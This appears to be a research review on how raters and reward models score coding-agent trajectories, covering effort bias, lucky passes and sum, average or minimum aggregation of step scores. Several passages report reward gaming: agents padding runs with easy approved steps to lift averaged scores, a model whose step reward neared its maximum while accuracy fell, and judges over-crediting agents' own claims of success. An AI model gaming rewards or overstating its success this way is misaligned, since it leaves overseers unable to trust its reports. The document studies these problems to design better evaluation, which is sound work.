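A judge that sees only the patch can't be swayed by a long log, but it also misses what the log shows about how the agent worked. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives the log to a separate review agent and measures whether this helps it find defects in the finished code. This tests whether the log contains useful information, not whether a longer log persuades a judge to give the same code a higher score.

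The log can reveal faults that the tests miss. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of the passing runs examined were "lucky passes", which succeeded despite a poor process, such as retrying blindly or never checking the result. A judge who scored the process accurately would disagree with the tests on about one passing run in ten. Some of those disagreements might be justified, since maintainers would reject many patches that pass the tests.

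Model judges can also recognise some failing runs from the log, as those that Liang and colleagues used as live monitors did. Cuadron and colleagues' overthinking scores helped choose between two attempts by o1 at the same task. These judges evidently didn't treat every sign of hard work as a sign of success, but the researchers had asked them to look for problems.

### When effort does go with quality

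A rater who prefers agents that test their work or reason for longer may choose better agents on average. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents that spend a larger share of their steps on validation tend to resolve more tasks, and the agents that Li and colleagues tested did better at higher reasoning effort.

The same preference can mislead a rater comparing two attempts by one agent. In Together AI's CoderForge runs, testing between edits was slightly more common in failed attempts than in successful attempts at the same task, so counting it as a sign of care would give extra credit to the failed attempt more often. Tests are informative to a rater because of their results and what the agent did next.

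## Would step-by-step ratings favour runs that fail?

Developers can train a coding agent on ratings of its individual steps as well as on whether its final patch passes the tests. There is a simple argument that such ratings would reward failure:

1. Raters approve of steps that look careful, such as reading a file, searching the code or running a test.
2. Failed runs contain more of these steps than successful ones.
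3. Step ratings therefore favour failed runs.

Whether step-by-step ratings favour failed runs depends mostly on which runs are compared and how their step scores are combined. Adding up the scores and comparing runs on different tasks is likely to favour failed runs. Averaging the scores and comparing attempts at the same task is much less likely to do so.

### Do raters approve of steps that look careful?

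Model judges sometimes favour runs that fail. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether a judge picks the better of two runs of the same task. The runs come from general tool-using agents rather than coding agents. When tools were irrelevant to the task, judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls to agents that answered directly, which the paper calls "effort bias". Judges also tended to credit an agent for retrying after an error, even when it repeated the failed call exactly.

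In the tasks where tools were irrelevant or unavailable, the better and worse runs had almost the same average length (1,363 and 1,358 tokens), so a simple preference for longer logs can't explain much of this. The judges seem to have reacted to the tool calls themselves. But the evidence for both tendencies comes from a reading of the judges' errors, and the paper gives no rate for either. The best judge still chose correctly in about 76% of these pairs.

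Padding that adds nothing may be less persuasive. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) added repeated sentences to good written answers and asked a small model which version was better. The model chose the padded version in 7.5% of English comparisons and 25% of Hindi ones. These figures are rough, since each rests on only ten texts. KC also built a version of the test that adds repeated steps to agents' logs, but reports no results from it.

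There is some evidence that model judges approve of careful-looking steps, but very little that developers do. The developers in Luo and colleagues' study were less satisfied when an agent took unnecessary precautions.

### Do failed runs contain more of these steps?

A rater that always scored the run with more steps higher would favour the failed run in about 69% of pairs drawn from a typical agent's runs on many tasks. For pairs of CoderForge attempts at the same task, with length counted in shell commands, it would favour the failed run about 53% of the time.

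Users' ratings of whole sessions are pooled across tasks, because each user brings a different task and usually rates one attempt at it. If a company trained on its best-rated sessions, users who rewarded effort would skew the training examples towards hard tasks, where many attempts fail. Rewarding effort would do much less harm if the company asked users to choose between two attempts at the same task.

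Some training methods automatically compare attempts at the same task. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer through its screen, gives the agent eight attempts at each goal. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a hard task raises all eight scores equally, the subtraction removes the increase. The link between length and failure across pooled tasks could still affect the scores, because a reward model trained on ratings from many tasks might learn to score long runs highly and then do the same for attempts at a single task.

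### The habits a reviewer would recommend

A rater may care less about the number of steps than about particular good habits. The table gives same-task results for several such habits from the blog analysis of CoderForge, again using only pairs in which only one run shows the habit.

| Habit | Share of informative pairs in which the successful run shows it |
|---|---|
| More than 20% of early shell commands run tests | 56.7% |
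| Opens a file named in an error message | 54.9% |
| Views a file before editing it | 48.2% |
| Searches before editing | 47.5% |
| Tests between edits | 44.9% |

A rater who always preferred the run that tests between edits would pick the failed run in about 55% of informative pairs, probably because a struggling agent has more chances to test. A run that fixes the bug with a single edit, for example, can't test between edits.

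The effect on ratings would be smaller over all pairs. If half the pairs were informative and the rater guessed on the rest, the failed run would win 0.5 × 55.1% + 0.5 × 50% = 52.6% of the time. The analysts don't report what proportion of pairs is actually informative for this habit.

A rater who approves of testing is partly right, because early testing is more common in successful runs. Pooled over tasks, tests made up 45.0% of early shell commands in successful SWE-rebench runs and 36.1% in failed ones. The gap was smaller in SWE-smith (42.6% and 37.9%) and R2E-Gym (31.2% and 28.3%). Successful SWE-rebench runs were also more likely to include a test before the first edit (91.4% compared with 86.3%).

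These results are compatible because one habit is measured as a share of the agent's work, while the other only has to occur once. For example, a successful run might have ten early shell commands, five of them tests, and one edit. A failed run might have twenty early commands, six of them tests, and four edits with tests between them. The failed run contains more tests and is the only one that tests between edits, but the successful run spends a larger share of its early commands on tests (50% against 30%). A rater who counts good steps will prefer the failed run, while one who looks at the share of commands spent on tests will prefer the successful one.

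### Adding up step scores or averaging them

The same difference arises when a program combines step scores into a score for the whole run. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on data-analysis agents, describes the sum and the mean as the typical methods.

Suppose a rater approves 95% of the steps in a successful 18-step run and 80% of the steps in a failed 56-step run. Each approved step earns one point, and the others earn none. A stricter method gives the whole run its lowest step score, so the run earns one point only if the rater approves every step. The last row gives the chance of that, assuming the rater judges each step independently.

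| Method | Successful run (18 steps) | Failed run (56 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.1 | 44.8 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Chance that the lowest score is 1 | 40% | Below 0.001% |

The rater approves a smaller share of the failed run's steps, yet that run's total score is more than twice the successful run's. The successful run would score higher only if the rater approved fewer than 31% of the failed run's steps (17.1/56).

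Subtracting a penalty for every step could correct this, but the penalty would have to be large. With a penalty of c points per step, the successful run scores 18(0.95 − c) and the failed run scores 56(0.80 − c), so the successful run scores higher only if c is above 0.73. An approved step would then add at most 0.27 points and any other step would subtract at least 0.73, which would give the agent a strong reason to stop early.

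*SeekJudge* averages its step scores so that a run doesn't score higher just for being longer. An agent can still raise its average by adding easy steps that the rater always approves. Twenty such steps would raise the successful run in the example from 0.95 to 37.1/38, or 0.98. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using averaged step scores as the reward. The reward approached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to 0.9 points below that of the untrained model. Using the lowest step score instead of the average prevented this, because adding good steps cannot raise the lowest score.

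Scoring a run by its lowest-rated step penalises long runs, however. If each step independently had a 95% chance of approval, the chance of every step being approved would be 6% for a 56-step run, compared with 40% for an 18-step run. An agent trained on this score might learn to take fewer steps even when the task needed more.

*Stop Summation* (2025) found that rewarding individual steps could lead to too many steps or too few, though it studied reasoning models rather than coding agents. Training on summed step scores made a model produce more thinking steps at the expense of working out the solution. Under another version of the reward, which penalised responses with more steps, the model learned to write everything as a single step.

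### The closest tests with coding agents

No study appears to have tested the whole argument that raters approve of careful-looking steps and that this gives failed runs higher scores. The closest is *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026), which built a process reward model for coding agents, meaning a model that scores each step of a run instead of its outcome. *SWE-Shepherd* trained the model on over 15,000 steps from SWE-bench runs. Rules, not people, supplied the scores, with credit for commands that ran successfully, relevant files opened, edits to the right file, test results and avoiding repetition.

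The average score was only slightly higher on resolved tasks (0.4894) than on unresolved ones (0.4818). If someone added up the scores in each run, a failed run would need only 1.6% more steps than a successful one to get the higher total, and the usual gap in length is far larger.

Dihan and Khan also used the model to guide an agent running GPT-5 mini on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. At each step, the agent took the candidate action with the highest score. Its runs shortened from 15.2 steps to 12.2, but it resolved 51% of the tasks instead of 57%, and the cost per task rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents. The six-task difference could be due to chance. Dihan and Khan suggest that actions that look good one at a time don't always lead to a correct patch.

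Human labels separate successful runs from failed ones better, at least with hindsight. For *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the researchers labelled the steps of several thousand runs by five models. Ineffective steps made up 22% of the steps in successful runs and 40% in failed ones. Correct changes to the code or environment made up 30% in successful runs and 21% in failed ones, and the remaining steps were useful exploration.

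If a rater approved every step except the ineffective ones, approval would be 78% for successful runs and 60% for failed ones. Averaging the ratings over each run would favour successful runs, but adding them up would favour a failed run if it were more than 30% longer (0.78/0.60 = 1.30). Mehtiyev and Assunção measured length gaps both below and above 30%. In OpenHands, for example, the gap was below 30% for GPT-5 and far above it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

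A rater without hindsight would probably be worse at telling successful runs from failed ones. The *CodeTracer* annotators had the reference solution. In successful runs, they looked for redundant steps and changes that the agent later reversed. In failed runs, they worked backwards from the failing test to the earliest mistake. This difference in procedure may explain some of the gap between 22% and 40%.

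### Orderly failures and messy successes

Ratings could also favour failed runs because many failures look orderly. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) scored the process in 1,815 OpenHands runs by eight models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a map of known ways to solve it. They then labelled every action as exploring, editing, verifying or bookkeeping. A run scored well if it covered the steps on the map and moved sensibly from exploring to editing to verifying.

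The process score separated successful from failed runs fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.766. This means that when a successful run was paired with a failed one, the failed run had the better score about 23% of the time. But the map requires other successful runs of the same task, which a person reviewing a new bug fix wouldn't have.

Sahoo and colleagues divide the 122 "lucky passes" among the 1,136 successful runs into five types:

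| Type of lucky pass | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 | 34.4% |
| Partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 | 33.6% |
| Short run with no verification | 19 | 15.6% |
| Unusual but valid approach | 15 | 12.3% |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% |

Runs that passed by trial and error made up under 4% of all successes. Each episode of blind retrying wasted an average of 11.4 steps in the "lucky" runs, compared with 2.7 in the best successful runs. The term "lucky" is too harsh for the 15 runs that took a different valid route.

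About 373 of the 679 failed runs (54.9%) stayed fairly close to a known solution. The score that Sahoo and colleagues use for these categories includes ten points for passing. Without those points, these failed runs score at least 40 and all the lucky passes score below 37, so anyone who ranked runs by this measure of process alone would place every one of these failed runs above every lucky pass.

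Process scores can also favour weaker models. GPT-4o solved the fewest tasks of the eight models (34.9%) but ranked third for process quality, even when its failed runs were included. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 77.3% but ranked sixth for process quality on its successful runs, partly because it produced many of the short runs with no verification. A rater who values an orderly process could therefore favour the agent that fails more often, even without preferring long runs.

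Single steps can mislead in the same way. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for scoring agents that operate desktop software, includes good actions from failed runs and bad actions from successful ones. Some of the bad actions looked reasonable but seriously hindered the task.

### The missing experiment

A direct test could use existing runs, since the SWE-rebench part of CoderForge alone has 3,381 tasks with both failed and successful runs. Researchers could draw one of each from every task and ask developers and model judges to score each step without knowing the outcome. The main result would be the share of pairs in which the failed run scores higher, calculated separately for the sum, average and lowest of the step scores. Other raters could choose between the two whole runs, to show whether rating step by step favours failed runs more or less often.

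For an 80% chance of detecting a true share of 55%, a study would need about 800 pairs. For a share of 53%, it would need about 2,200. At the average run lengths in that collection, 800 pairs contain roughly 100,000 steps, so people could rate only a sample and model judges would have to rate the rest.

This would show whether ratings favour failed runs, but not whether visible effort is the reason. Testing that would require showing raters the same patch with different logs. Researchers could add harmless file views and repeated tests to a copy of a log, much as KC proposes, and randomly assign each rater the original or the padded copy. Any difference in scores would come from the padding. The added steps should resemble what agents do, because a block of identical steps is easy to recognise as filler.

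### Hiding length and comparing attempts at one task

Hiding a run's length from raters does nothing if a program later adds up their scores, because a longer run has more scores to add. Raters who see one step at a time already don't know the run's length.

Hiding a run's length from someone rating the whole run means showing them only the patch or a shortened log. This also hides blind retries and missing tests, which the rater should notice. It would not remove a preference for busy-looking steps either, since the judges in *Aligning Agents via Planning* favoured unnecessary tool calls in runs of nearly equal average length.

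Comparing attempts at the same task has better evidence behind it. In CoderForge, it removed most of the link between length and failure. But the comparison doesn't correct a preference for testing between edits, which favours the failed run even when both runs attempt the same task. It also requires several attempts at every task, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that each attempt by a coding agent needs many model calls and commands.

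Judges may also be less accurate when they compare two long logs. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, accuracy fell faster with log length for judges that compared two runs than for models that scored one run at a time. Several of the judges comparing pairs did worse than chance on inputs over 32,000 tokens. Most of the Qwen3-Coder-480B runs that Srinivasan and colleagues analysed were individually longer than that, so a pair of full coding logs would usually be well over 32,000 tokens.

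### Rating with the outcome known

A rater who knows that the patch failed is less likely to rate the work behind it highly. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* has the agent's own model compare several attempts at a task, then uses its preferences to adjust the reward from the tests. The adjustment is capped so that every passing run still earns a higher reward than every failing one.

Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and ratings can move either by at most 0.4. The worst-rated pass then earns 0.6 and the best-rated failure 0.4, so ratings cannot put a failed run ahead of a successful one. But if every attempt at a task fails, only the ratings determine which earns the most, and a rater who values effort could still reward the longest failure.

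This remedy needs reliable tests, which are often missing where developers would want ratings. Errors in the tests would also carry over into the ratings. Hindsight can also make ratings unfair, because a sensible investigation may look pointless once the rater knows the bug was somewhere else.

Outcomes can inform ratings even when they are known for only a small set of runs. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) addresses judges' tendency to accept an agent's account of its own success. It repeatedly revises the judge's written instructions against runs with known outcomes, after which the judge can score new runs without tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) trains a model to read a coding agent's entire run and predict only whether it resolved the task. This leaves no step scores to add up, but such a model might learn to recognise hard tasks instead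 of bad attempts, as many monitors of unfinished runs seem to.

### Penalising repetition without punishing checks

A penalty for repeated actions would lower the scores of runs stuck in loops, but it could also penalise rerunning a test after an edit. *SWE-Shepherd* rewarded agents for avoiding repetition, and the agent it guided took fewer steps and resolved slightly fewer tasks. The reward had several other parts, so we can't tell from this result whether the agent skipped useful checks.

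Nineteen of the successful runs in *AgentLens* were short and included no verification. A penalty on length or repetition would barely affect these runs, and training on them could teach an agent that checking is optional. Such an agent would submit more broken patches on harder tasks, where a first edit is often wrong.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) avoids some of this risk by requiring progress before it rewards brevity. It uses the developers' fix to list the facts an agent must discover and the work it must do, such as finding the faulty file, reproducing the bug and validating the change. A step earns credit for establishing one of these facts or completing some of this work, but not for reaching a conclusion that the evidence doesn't yet support. Among candidate stretches of work that make enough progress, the method keeps the shortest as a training example.

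Models trained on about 1,800 of these examples resolved up to 10.8 percentage points more SWE-bench Verified tasks than models trained on ordinary successful runs, at about 15% lower cost per task. This is the best evidence that training can shorten runs without making agents less successful. However, 10.8 points was the largest gain among several comparisons, and the method requires a finished fix for every training task. Training on all successful runs also has a drawback, because 7.6% to 9.3% of the successful runs in the ordinary data used all 100 iterations without finishing normally.

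*SWE-MILE* (2026) also rewards progress rather than activity. It bases each step's reward on the change in a total that combines how much of the relevant files the agent has seen and how many of the benchmark's tests its current patch passes. If progress goes from 0 to 0.6 over a run, the changes add up to 0.6 whether the run took 18 steps or 56. Rereading a file adds nothing, because the method counts only the highest exposure reached so far. The calculation requires hidden tests and a list of the relevant files, so it can't score work on a new bug. A final test run that leaves the code unchanged doesn't affect measured progress, so the method neither penalises the agent for running one nor directly rewards it.
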